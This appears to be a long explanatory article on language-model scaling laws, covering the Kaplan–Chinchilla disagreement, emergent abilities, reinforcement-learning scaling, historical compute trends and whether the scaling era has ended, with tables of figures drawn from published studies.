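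Progress also looks faster when measured only by the loss above the floor. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) points out that under the 2022 formula this part of the loss falls with compute as $C^{-0.178}$, so halving it takes about 50 times the compute. The figure of a million is for halving the whole loss, most of which no model can remove.

### One budget divided by each rule

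Gopher's training compute was $5.76 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues give the best model size as $1.3 \times 10^9 \times C_{\min}^{0.73}$ parameters, where $C_{\min}$ is in units of $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. At their recommended batch size, $C_{\min}$ is half the compute actually used, or 3,333 units for Gopher. Since $3{,}333^{0.73} \approx 373$, the formula gives 485 billion parameters. Training compute is $C \approx 6ND$ for $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens, so a model of that size could be trained on 198 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' first method gives 67 billion parameters and, with the same compute, 1.43 trillion tokens. The table also includes a smaller compute budget and the loss according to the refitted formula.

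| Budget (FLOP) | Rule | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{21}$ | Kaplan | 4.68 | 36 | 7.6 | 2.314 |
| $10^{21}$ | Hoffmann | 2.86 | 58 | 20 | 2.306 |
| $5.76 \times 10^{23}$ | Kaplan | 485 | 198 | 0.4 | 2.013 |
| $5.76 \times 10^{23}$ | Hoffmann | 67 | 1,430 | 21 | 1.974 |

The choice makes little difference at the smaller budget, but at the larger one the recommended sizes differ by a factor of seven. The gap widens as compute increases because the exponents differ.

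The formula behind the predicted losses comes from Hoffmann and colleagues' own runs, so those losses can't show which rule is better. But they also tested both rules directly. With $10^{21}$ FLOP, they trained models of 4.74 and 2.80 billion parameters, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as Gopher. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. It did better in 51 subjects and worse in four.

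Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher is strong evidence that Gopher was too large for its compute budget, though it comes from only two runs at that scale. Chinchilla also used a better optimizer and kept a more precise copy of its parameters during training. Both changes helped smaller models in separate tests, so some of the advantage did not come from how compute was divided between model size and training data.

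### Why the two rules disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during a run, but Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for all their models, so shorter runs stopped before the rate had come down. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, similarly attributes the 2020 result to measurements from early in training.

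In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 2020 set-up, then made one correction at a time and measured the exponent relating the best model size to compute after each step.

| Correction | Exponent |
|---|---|
| None (the 2020 set-up) | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the output layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
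| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and learning rate for each model size, with no lowering of the rate | 0.50 |

The first correction is to include the computation of the output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary. This layer takes a large share of a small model's computation, as it did in the 2014 translation model. Leaving it out understated the compute of the largest models by about 10% and that of the smallest by about 90%.

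Warm-up is the opening stretch of training, during which the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues made it 1.57 billion tokens long for every model. For many of the smaller budgets, that was at least as much data as the whole run should have used. Small models had to train past the warm-up to do well, so they seemed to need more data than they did, and data seemed to matter less as budgets grew. The fixed batch size caused a similar problem, because it left small models with only a few hundred updates. The learning-rate schedule, which Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected, changed the exponent by only 0.03.

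Pearce and Song found a simpler explanation by calculation. They applied the 2022 formula to the model sizes of 2020 and, like Kaplan and colleagues, did not count the parameters in the vocabulary tables. This gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the published 0.73. The tables hold a large share of a small model's parameters, and that share shrinks as the model grows. The other parameters therefore grow faster than the total, so counting only them makes it seem that model size should grow quickly. As a check, Pearce and Song trained five tiny models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 with the tables counted and 0.74 without.

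The two explanations overlap, since both trace much of the error to leaving out parts of the model that matter at small scale. They differ on how much of the error comes from warm-up and tuning, perhaps partly because they used different figures for Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, which was 0.88 before adjusting for batch size and 0.73 afterwards. Porian and colleagues began near 0.88, while Pearce and Song aimed for 0.73. Under either explanation, the 2020 rule described small models well enough but failed when developers extrapolated it to models a hundred times larger.

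### Limits of the formulas

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter minimises loss for a given training budget but leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that many developers deliberately train smaller models on far more data than the rule suggests. By the refitted formula, a model with 33.5 billion parameters, half the size in the table, would reach the same loss of 1.974 after 3.8 trillion tokens. Training it would take about a third more compute, but running it would take half as much compute per token. The savings would offset the extra training compute after about 2.9 trillion tokens of use.

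The supply of training data is a harder limit. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with one trillion parameters needs 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion needs 216 trillion. If a developer can find only 20 trillion tokens, the refitted formula gives a loss of 1.878 for a one-trillion-parameter model and 1.846 for an infinitely large one. Enlarging the model beyond one trillion parameters would therefore reduce the loss by at most 0.032.

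The formula cannot reliably predict what happens when a developer reuses text many times, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it only to runs that each used less than their full collection of text. It also does not account for differences in data quality. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which better data lowered the optimal number of tokens per parameter. A shortage of text therefore need not stop progress, but these formulas cannot be used to estimate how much reuse or better selection would help.

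The form of the equation is a guess that fits the data. Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theory for any of their laws and so could not say when to trust them. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best model size fell below a straight-line trend at high compute, which suggests that even their rule may recommend models that are too large. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the 2020 and 2022 formulas. On one set of training runs, this cut the error in predicting larger models by about two-thirds, from 1.48 to 0.47. For the most distant predictions, which matter most to anyone planning a much bigger model, the error fell only from 2.46 to 2.32.

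### Whether falling loss predicts ability

Even a perfect formula for loss would not settle whether the scaling hypothesis is true. Kaplan and colleagues made this point themselves, comparing loss to economic growth, which can be smooth even when it doesn't show the particular inventions behind it.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. GPT-3's sudden improvement at arithmetic looked like an example. The paper argues that nobody can predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. If that is right, a developer can forecast the next model's loss without knowing what new abilities it will have.

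In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the choice of metric creates the jump. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) summarises the idea with the function $x^n$, which turns steady gains into a sudden rise. For example, suppose a task has a ten-digit answer and the test gives credit only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its expected score is $p^{10}$.

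| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |

The values in the left column rise steadily, but a researcher who tests only a few model sizes and looks only at the right column will see no improvement and then a sudden jump.

The reply works well for long exact answers, but several later papers dispute that it covers every case. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some jumps persist under other metrics, for example in modular arithmetic and in translation between French and English. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that a smooth metric can also mislead, by rising when the model has learned nothing useful.

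One smooth metric, the Brier score, adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. On questions with four options, each correct equally often, a model that always puts all its confidence in option A scores 1.5 on average. If it instead gives every option 25%, it scores 0.75. The score has halved, but the model still cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. Steady improvement of this kind could hide a real jump in ability that comes later.

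The same paper proposes defining emergence by loss instead of size. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), that paper found that some abilities appear once pre-training loss falls below a certain level, and that this threshold remains even with smooth metrics. On this view, loss is a good guide to ability, but finding each threshold requires a model that has already crossed it.

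The dispute mixes the question of whether sudden jumps in ability are real with the question of whether they are predictable. A model with 60% accuracy per digit is almost useless to someone who needs correct ten-digit answers, while one with 95% accuracy is very useful, so for that person the jump is real. Forecasters could still have predicted it by tracking per-digit accuracy. The metric explanation therefore weakens the claim that sudden abilities are unpredictable in principle. It helps less in practice, because forecasters must know in advance which task to measure and what counts as partial success.

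### Predicting benchmark scores and the results of reinforcement learning

Recent work tries to predict benchmark scores directly rather than through loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a simple law links training compute to benchmark accuracy. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) adds the amount of text in the prompt as a second variable. Its formula has one term for compute and one for context, and each levels off. The formula held for models left out of the fit across a thousandfold range of compute.

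*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) is more cautious. Models with similar training compute differ widely in how well they reason and follow instructions, partly because developers use different data and designs. The paper therefore estimates the score that a given amount of pre-training compute makes attainable after further training. The results are probably compatible, because a developer who changes only the scale can forecast scores quite well, while an outsider who knows only a model's compute can estimate little more than a range.

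None of this covers reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily after pre-training. There the usual measure is the share of problems solved, which cannot exceed 100%, so a power law in loss does not carry over. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

$R_0$ is the share solved at the start, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model is halfway between them, and $B$ sets how steep the rise is. If a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60% and $B = 1$, it solves 40% at the midpoint, 56% with ten times that compute and 59.6% with a hundred times. Curves fitted to the early part of training closely matched the final results. Some methods that led at small budgets fell behind at large ones, so a developer who compares methods only in short runs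 can choose one that does worse at scale.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) objects that most training runs stop long before the ceiling becomes visible. It compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler law in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. The simpler law must eventually fail because scores cannot exceed 100%, but both laws fitted almost perfectly over the range of the experiments. For mathematics, both also reliably predicted results at up to twice the compute used for the fit. Predictions for coding and planning were less steady.

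*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found regularities in reinforcement learning outside language models too: the best model size, batch size and learning rate all follow power laws in compute. For language models, though, forecasting to twice the compute is a short extrapolation. Kaplan and colleagues' law for pre-training held over a roughly hundred-million-fold range, but its rule for dividing compute still failed at larger scales.

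## When the scaling era began and whether it has ended

People often call the recent history of AI "the scaling era", but they disagree about when it began, and since late 2024 some have said it is over. Records of how much compute researchers used can settle part of this disagreement. The rest depends on what the term means, because compute can grow quickly for years before anyone adopts scaling as a strategy.

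### Training compute from 1952 to 2022

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, analysed 121 systems published over seventy years. A system qualified if it learned from data, advanced the state of the art and was notable, for example because more than 1,000 later papers cited it. Systems from 2020 onwards were too new for citation counts, so the researchers judged their notability themselves. They plotted the logarithm of training compute against publication date and fitted straight lines, since a straight line means a constant doubling time.

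| Period and systems | Doubling time in months (95% interval) | Growth in one year | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010, all | 21.3 (17.0 to 29.3) | 1.5-fold | 50-fold |
| 2010 to 2022, all but the largest | 5.7 (4.3 to 9.0) | 4.3-fold | 2.2 million-fold |
| Late 2015 to 2022, the largest | 9.9 (7.7 to 17.1) | 2.3-fold | 4,500-fold |

Before 2010, training computation grew at close to the rate of Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. Researchers in those decades mostly relied on better chips for extra computation. The later four-fold yearly growth was faster than chips were improving, so it also required the move to GPUs, then more of them at once, longer training runs and bigger budgets.

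The compute figures cover only the final training run, not trial runs. The trend was similar for vision systems (6.0 months) and language systems (4.8 months), but game-playing systems showed no consistent trend.

### Why an earlier estimate was 3.4 months

In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez at OpenAI estimated that training compute doubled every 3.4 months. At that rate, compute would grow about 200,000-fold in five years, compared with about 1,500-fold if it doubled every 5.7 months.

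Amodei and Hernandez used 15 systems from 2012 to 2018. Their data ended just after DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, game-playing programs that used far more compute than almost anything else at the time. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to roughly the same years, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months across 31 systems, so the two datasets agree. They considered two explanations: either a single trend slowed after 2017, or a separate group of very large models appeared in late 2015 and made the fitted trend steeper.

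They preferred the second explanation, partly because the 3.4-month trend failed so quickly. Alex Lyzhov had pointed out in 2021 that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest model of mid-2020 would have used about 550 times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

Their figures also suggest a simpler reason to distrust the fast estimate. Leaving out the largest models lengthens the doubling time for those years only from 3.7 to 4.5 months, less than half the way to 5.7. And the line for all systems up to the end of 2017 ends at $10^{21}$ FLOP, while the line for the years after it starts at $5 \times 10^{19}$, though typical training runs did not suddenly shrink twenty-fold. The systems are so scattered that a line fitted to five years of them can easily be too steep, and 3.4 months was probably in part an accident of when the data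 stopped.

### Whether the largest models are a separate group

Sevilla and colleagues chose the large-scale group by eye, then looked for a statistical rule that reproduced their choice. They settled on including any system whose log compute is at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for its time. This threshold is low enough that about 22% of a normal distribution lies above it. In the data from 2016 to 2022, 19 of 79 systems (24%) met it, so the rule would have selected about as many "large-scale" models if no separate group existed.

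They listed 13 systems that could reasonably go on either side of the line, and wrote that they were not confident in the distinction. Lowering the threshold changed the group's doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months, which shows that the growth rate is stable but doesn't show that the group is a real category.

Systems that set a new record for compute give better evidence of a break. With the two strongest AlphaGo versions excluded as outliers, record compute doubled every 7.2 months before 2016 and every 7.5 months afterwards, so the pace hardly changed. But the level jumped about 300-fold, from $3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP at the end of the earlier trend line to $10^{21}$ FLOP at the start of the later one.

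The likely cause is that large companies began to pay for a few exceptional projects. Outside estimates put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $35 million, of AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft, at $12 million, and of GPT-3 at $4.6 million. These estimates are very rough, since GPT-3 used more compute than AlphaGo Zero yet supposedly cost an eighth as much, and cheaper chips probably explain only part of the difference. Sevilla and colleagues said that without inside knowledge they could not tell whether such projects were a new kind of investment or the continuation of a trend.

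### Five possible starting dates

Each candidate for the start of the era gives the term a different meaning.

| Start | Event | What "the scaling era" then means |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Growth in training compute speeds up | Researchers across the field use several times more compute each year |
| 2012 | AlexNet wins the ImageNet competition | Large networks trained on GPUs publicly beat other methods |
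| 2014 | The sequence-to-sequence model | A researcher claims that enough size and data guarantee success |
| Late 2015 | AlphaGo | Companies fund a few exceptionally large training runs |
| 2019 to 2020 | GPT-2, scaling laws and GPT-3 | Developers enlarge one design on purpose and forecast the result |

The scaling era could be dated from 2010 or 2012, and compute data fit both dates about equally well. Starting the fit in 2010 gives a doubling time of 5.6 months and starting it in 2012 gives 5.7, with no visible break at either date. Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 because nothing about AlexNet was entirely new. By 2009 one group had trained a 100-million-parameter network, larger than AlexNet, on GPUs, and the digit-recognition networks of 2010 were as deep as AlexNet. Speech researchers had also accepted deep networks before AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in September 2012. The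 case for 2012 therefore rests on the publicity and size of AlexNet's win.

The 2014 translation model took a lot of compute to train for its time. The trend line for all systems since 2010 puts a model published that September at about $10^{18}$ FLOP. One of the LSTMs used about twice that amount by the lowest estimate, and the ensemble of five used more than fifty times that amount by the highest. But training compute did not grow faster afterwards. Its doubling time was 5.3 months from 2010 to 2016 and 5.9 months from 2016 to 2022 for all but the largest systems. The doubling time for language models' parameter counts did fall, from 18–24 months to 4–8 months, but earlier work by Sevilla and others dates that change to between 2016 and 2018.

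The case for tracing scaling to the paper therefore rests on the argument Sutskever made when he presented it. In December 2024, when he accepted the Test of Time award, he returned to his old slide about guaranteed success and said it was arguably the beginning of the scaling hypothesis. In the same talk he dated the age of pre-training from GPT-2 and GPT-3. A year later, in the Dwarkesh Patel podcast interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research, which would include his own 2014 paper, and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, though he said the dates were approximate.

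The best date for the start of scaling as a deliberate strategy is 2019 to 2020, when the scaling laws and GPT-3 gave developers a reason to build models a hundred times larger. As a practice, scaling is better dated to 2010. Compute had already been doubling roughly every six months for four years when the sequence-to-sequence paper appeared. The paper did not give developers a reason to build much larger models, because it did not show how performance depends on size. The claim that it started the scaling era is defensible if it means that Sutskever stated his belief in scaling early and publicly, with a large working system as support.

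### The argument that pre-training will run out of data

Sutskever said in the 2024 talk that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever predicts major shift in AI development* (2024). He expected this because computing power keeps growing but the supply of new text on the internet does not. He suggested that models might generate their own training data, or weigh several answers before choosing one.

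Sutskever's premise is sound. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, the best amount of data grows as the square root of compute. If compute grows five-fold a year, training text has to grow 2.2-fold a year, or about ten-fold every three years, which is faster than people write it. But Sutskever's prediction is limited to pre-training "as we know it". Developers who reuse text, select it better or have models write more of it are still doing pre-training, and his prediction does not cover how well that will work.

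In the interview with Patel, he also explained why scaling had taken over. A company that adds compute and data to a known recipe can be fairly sure of getting a better model, while a company that pays for research may get nothing. Managers preferred the safer investment, and in his view nearly everyone ended up scaling. He doubted that a further hundred-fold increase in scale would transform what models can do, though he agreed it would make a difference.

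One reason Sutskever gave for the doubt is that models generalise much worse than people do, which is a separate problem from the supply of text. Suppose one student practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and another for 100, and both do very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks current models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and generate variations of them. That would explain why a model can score very well on hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one and then bring back the first.

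The refitted formula predicts that, with enough data, a hundred times more compute would remove 56% of the loss that better training can remove. But the formula applies only to text like the training text, so scaling laws cannot resolve Sutskever's objection, which is about performance on everything else.

He also has an interest in the matter. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion, much less than its largest rivals, so it benefits from the view that new ideas need only moderate amounts of compute. He supported that view by noting that AlexNet ran on two GPUs and that no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64. Patel replied that people adopted the Transformer only after it had been shown to work at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. So even on his account, somebody has to test a promising idea at large scale before others can rely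 on it.

Headlines soon reported that Sutskever had declared the end of scaling. Within days he posted a clarification, which The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) summarised as saying that scaling current methods will keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that something important will still be missing. His claim is about where scaling leads, and it is compatible with many more years of growth.

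### GPT-5 and the shift to reinforcement learning

The best evidence for an end to scaling is OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly a hundred times the training compute of the one before. According to the news site Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about $10^{27}$ FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that it used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model.

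Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training had begun to deliver more performance per dollar than pre-training. Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after pre-training, and until 2024 it usually took about a hundredth as much compute. Then developers learned to use reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer get the same performance with a tenth as much pre-training. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training matches one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of ordinary post-training, so the total cost falls from $202 million to $22 million.

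OpenAI could have sought both benefits by applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time. Post-training a larger model takes more compute per experiment and more high-quality practice tasks, and competitors, especially Anthropic, were already ahead in coding. Epoch AI is reconstructing events from the outside, but its account fits the estimate that OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, as it ran larger experiments before a smaller final training run.

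Scores on broad tests support the view that pre-training still worked but had become the slower way to improve models. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single number, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

| Model | Release | Type | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Non-reasoning | 126.2 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Reasoning | 142.7 |
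| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Non-reasoning | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Reasoning | 139.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Non-reasoning | 137.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Reasoning | 150.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Reasoning | 162.5 |

GPT-4.5 scored 11 points above GPT-4 and higher than any earlier non-reasoning model, so a much larger pre-training run produced a much better model. In the personal newsletter post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow reached a similar conclusion using Meta's Llama 3 models. The eight text-only models that Meta released in 2024 range from 1 to 405 billion parameters, and their benchmark scores give a rough line relating performance to pre-training compute. GPT-4.5, with about ten times the compute of GPT-4, fell on or above that line. The method assumes that OpenAI's models improve with compute at the same rate as Meta's,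 which nobody outside OpenAI can check.

But by February 2025, methods that used less compute had achieved more. DeepSeek had built R1 by applying reinforcement learning to V3's base model, and R1, released a month after V3, scored 6.6 points higher. GPT-5 later beat GPT-4.5 by 12 points with less training compute.

Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models of September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The second figure slightly understates the potential of pre-training, because the record for non-reasoning models stops at GPT-4.5, after which developers put their best efforts into reasoning models. Epoch AI also dates the speed-up in the index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. Still, the scores do not appear to be stagnating. An update of 5 November 2026 to Epoch AI's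 *Trends in AI* (2026) still gives a rate of 14 points a year.

Whether scaling has ended depends on what counts as scaling. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute, because the model has to write out long attempts and learns only a little from each one. Sutskever told Patel that he would hardly call this scaling, and that the useful question is whether a developer could use the same compute more productively. On that view, an age of scaling is a period when everybody already knows the most productive way to use compute, which from 2020 to 2024 was more pre-training. That period seems to have ended. If scaling means getting better models by using more compute in whatever way works best, it has continued without a break.

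Scaling post-training instead of pre-training also cannot go on for long. By one estimate, compute for this kind of post-training grows ten-fold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training compute after eight months. At that point, tripling post-training compute would double the total. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not released the figure needed to test the prediction.

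### Compute after GPT-5

People have announced the end of compute growth before. Lyzhov concluded in 2021 that growth had stalled, because GPT-3 used barely more compute than AlphaGo Zero. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser argued in 2022 that costs, chip supply and engineering problems made the trend unsustainable, and that a slowdown might already have started. But according to Epoch AI, the compute used for leading language models has grown about five-fold a year since 2020, or roughly ten-thousand-fold in all. Lyzhov mistakenly judged the trend from two flagship models, and anyone who judges it from GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 risks making the same mistake.

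Recent evidence for that growth rate is thinner. As of July 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was still that of xAI's Grok 4, released a year earlier, which used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. This is 1,600 times the compute used for GPT-3, so compute grew about 4.2-fold a year between the two. Had the trend continued, somebody would have used around $2.5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP by mid-2026. Perhaps nobody did, or perhaps a company did and has not disclosed it. Developers do not publish the training compute of their closed 2026 models or how they divide it between pre-training and reinforcement learning, so outsiders cannot tell whether pre-training compute has started growing again.

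Outside observers can see the data centres and chips. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equal to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running at 30% of peak speed, it could repeat Grok 4's training run in about two weeks, or complete a run twenty times as large in nine months. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have more than twice Colossus 2's capacity by January 2028. This doesn't prove that companies will use the machines for pre-training, since they also need them for experiments and for serving customers. But they would have less reason to build these sites if they had given up on large training runs.

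METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed Anthropic's research using evidence from inside the company and published its findings in November 2026. According to Globaia's summary, METR saw no clear bottleneck in data, compute or algorithms over the following 12 months. If that is right, the shortage of text that Sutskever described had not yet become a serious obstacle at Anthropic. But the finding is hard to weigh because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, and METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

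The present five-fold annual growth in training compute will be hard to sustain for reasons unrelated to text. Most of it comes from spending more money, since training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year while the computation a dollar buys rises only about 1.5-fold. Longer training runs have also contributed. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year and around 2027 will reach about nine months, the length beyond which longer runs make little economic sense. If training time stopped growing, compute growth would fall to about 3.6-fold a year unless developers added chips faster.

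Chip production sets an even lower limit. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. If the largest training run grows five-fold a year while the world's capacity grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of that capacity doubles every year, so a share of 1% would become 64% in six years. The leading developers can still grow faster than the chip supply because they use only part of the world's AI chips and can outbid other buyers. Once they hold most of the supply, Epoch AI expects their growth to depend on how fast the industry makes chips, and speeding up production would be difficult when companies already spend nearly a trillion dollars a year on AI infrastructure.

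## How much of the gain came from scale and how much from better methods

Growing compute budgets explain only part of the progress since 2010, because researchers also learned to get more out of each operation. To compare the two, they need a common unit, and most use compute itself. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which training compute would have to rise to bring the same benefit without it. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by this gain. For example:

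- An old method needs $4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one needs $10^{20}$, so the compute-equivalent gain is 4.
- A run of $10^{21}$ FLOP with the new method has an effective compute of $4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP.

The second line holds only if a gain measured at one budget also holds at a budget ten times larger. Most attempts to divide credit for progress have relied on that assumption, but recent experiments suggest it fails for the most important changes.

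### Sutton's argument and Brooks's reply

The best-known argument for crediting compute is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use ever more computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge of a subject. In his account, researchers treat the computation available for a single project as fixed, so adding human knowledge is the obvious way to improve a system. This helps at first, but computation gets steadily cheaper. Much more of it soon becomes available, and the built-in knowledge then makes the system harder to scale.

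Sutton's clearest example is chess, where deep search defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Search and learning from self-play had similar success in Go about 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat systems with hand-built knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Sutton saw deep learning as the latest step away from hand-built knowledge.

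A week later the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. People designed convolution to let a network recognise an object anywhere in a picture, and he thought that having the network learn this would take many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the architecture and training procedure, and collect and label the data. Brooks added that some built-in knowledge was still missing. One vision network mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a speed limit sign. No person would make this mistake, because people know that stop signs are red and can judge colour in any light.

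AlexNet outperformed Google's much larger network, which had no shared filters. This suggests that Brooks is right about convolution, but Sutton also listed convolution among the few assumptions that modern vision networks keep. His claim is about which methods last, so a new architecture that keeps improving with more compute supports it. Neither essay gives a way to work out how much of the progress came from compute.

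### Reaching old results with less compute

One way to measure the contribution of better methods is to track how much compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained well-known image networks, mostly from public code, and counted the compute each one needed to match AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1%. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Moore's law would have made computation about 11 times cheaper over the same period.

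| Network | Reduction in passes through the data | Reduction in compute per pass | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet used more than twice as much compute per pass as AlexNet but needed only one-eleventh as many passes. Hernandez and Brown credited the overall gain mainly to sparser connections, residual connections, automated search for good designs, normalisation of each layer's values, and a better choice of network size. Compute for one network fell by a factor of 2.1 when it was shrunk to suit the target, which required no new invention.

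The figure of 44 depends on some arbitrary details. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if it had stopped there, the factor would have been 30. Hernandez and Brown also gave the newer networks a smoother learning-rate schedule, which often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" found that, in translation, a Transformer matched the 2014 sequence-to-sequence result three years later with 61 times less compute. That factor depends on an uncertain estimate of the 2014 compute. The 2014 score also came from five networks combined, which takes a lot of compute for the improvement it gives over a single network.

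Hernandez and Brown then multiplied the growth in compute by the gain in efficiency. OpenAI had estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold from 2012 to 2018. Training a model to AlexNet-level performance had become 25 times as efficient by 2018, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. Better methods account for 20% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Hernandez and Brown called this calculation speculative, and it does combine efficiency on one vision task with the compute used to train game-playing systems.

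They thought that 25 was probably too low. Their method measures progress only after somebody has reached the target, so it leaves out AlexNet's own advance over earlier systems. They suggested that enlarging an early game-playing network until it matched AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times AlphaGo's compute. If so, better methods contribute most when a result is new, and this approach cannot measure those contributions.

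### An estimate from 231 language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated the gain from published results instead. They collected the size, training data, publication date and test perplexity of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. To these they fitted a version of Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law that includes the date:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{\alpha'(Y - Y_0)}, \quad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{\beta'(Y - Y_0)}$$

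$Y$ is the publication date and $Y_0$ is a reference year. The rates $\alpha'$ and $\beta'$ describe how fast better methods increase the value of each parameter and each token. For instance, if effective data doubles every year, a 2020 model trained on 10 billion tokens is equivalent to a 2017 model trained on 80 billion. Training compute is proportional to $N$ times $D$, so the two rates add up to the growth in effective compute from better methods alone.

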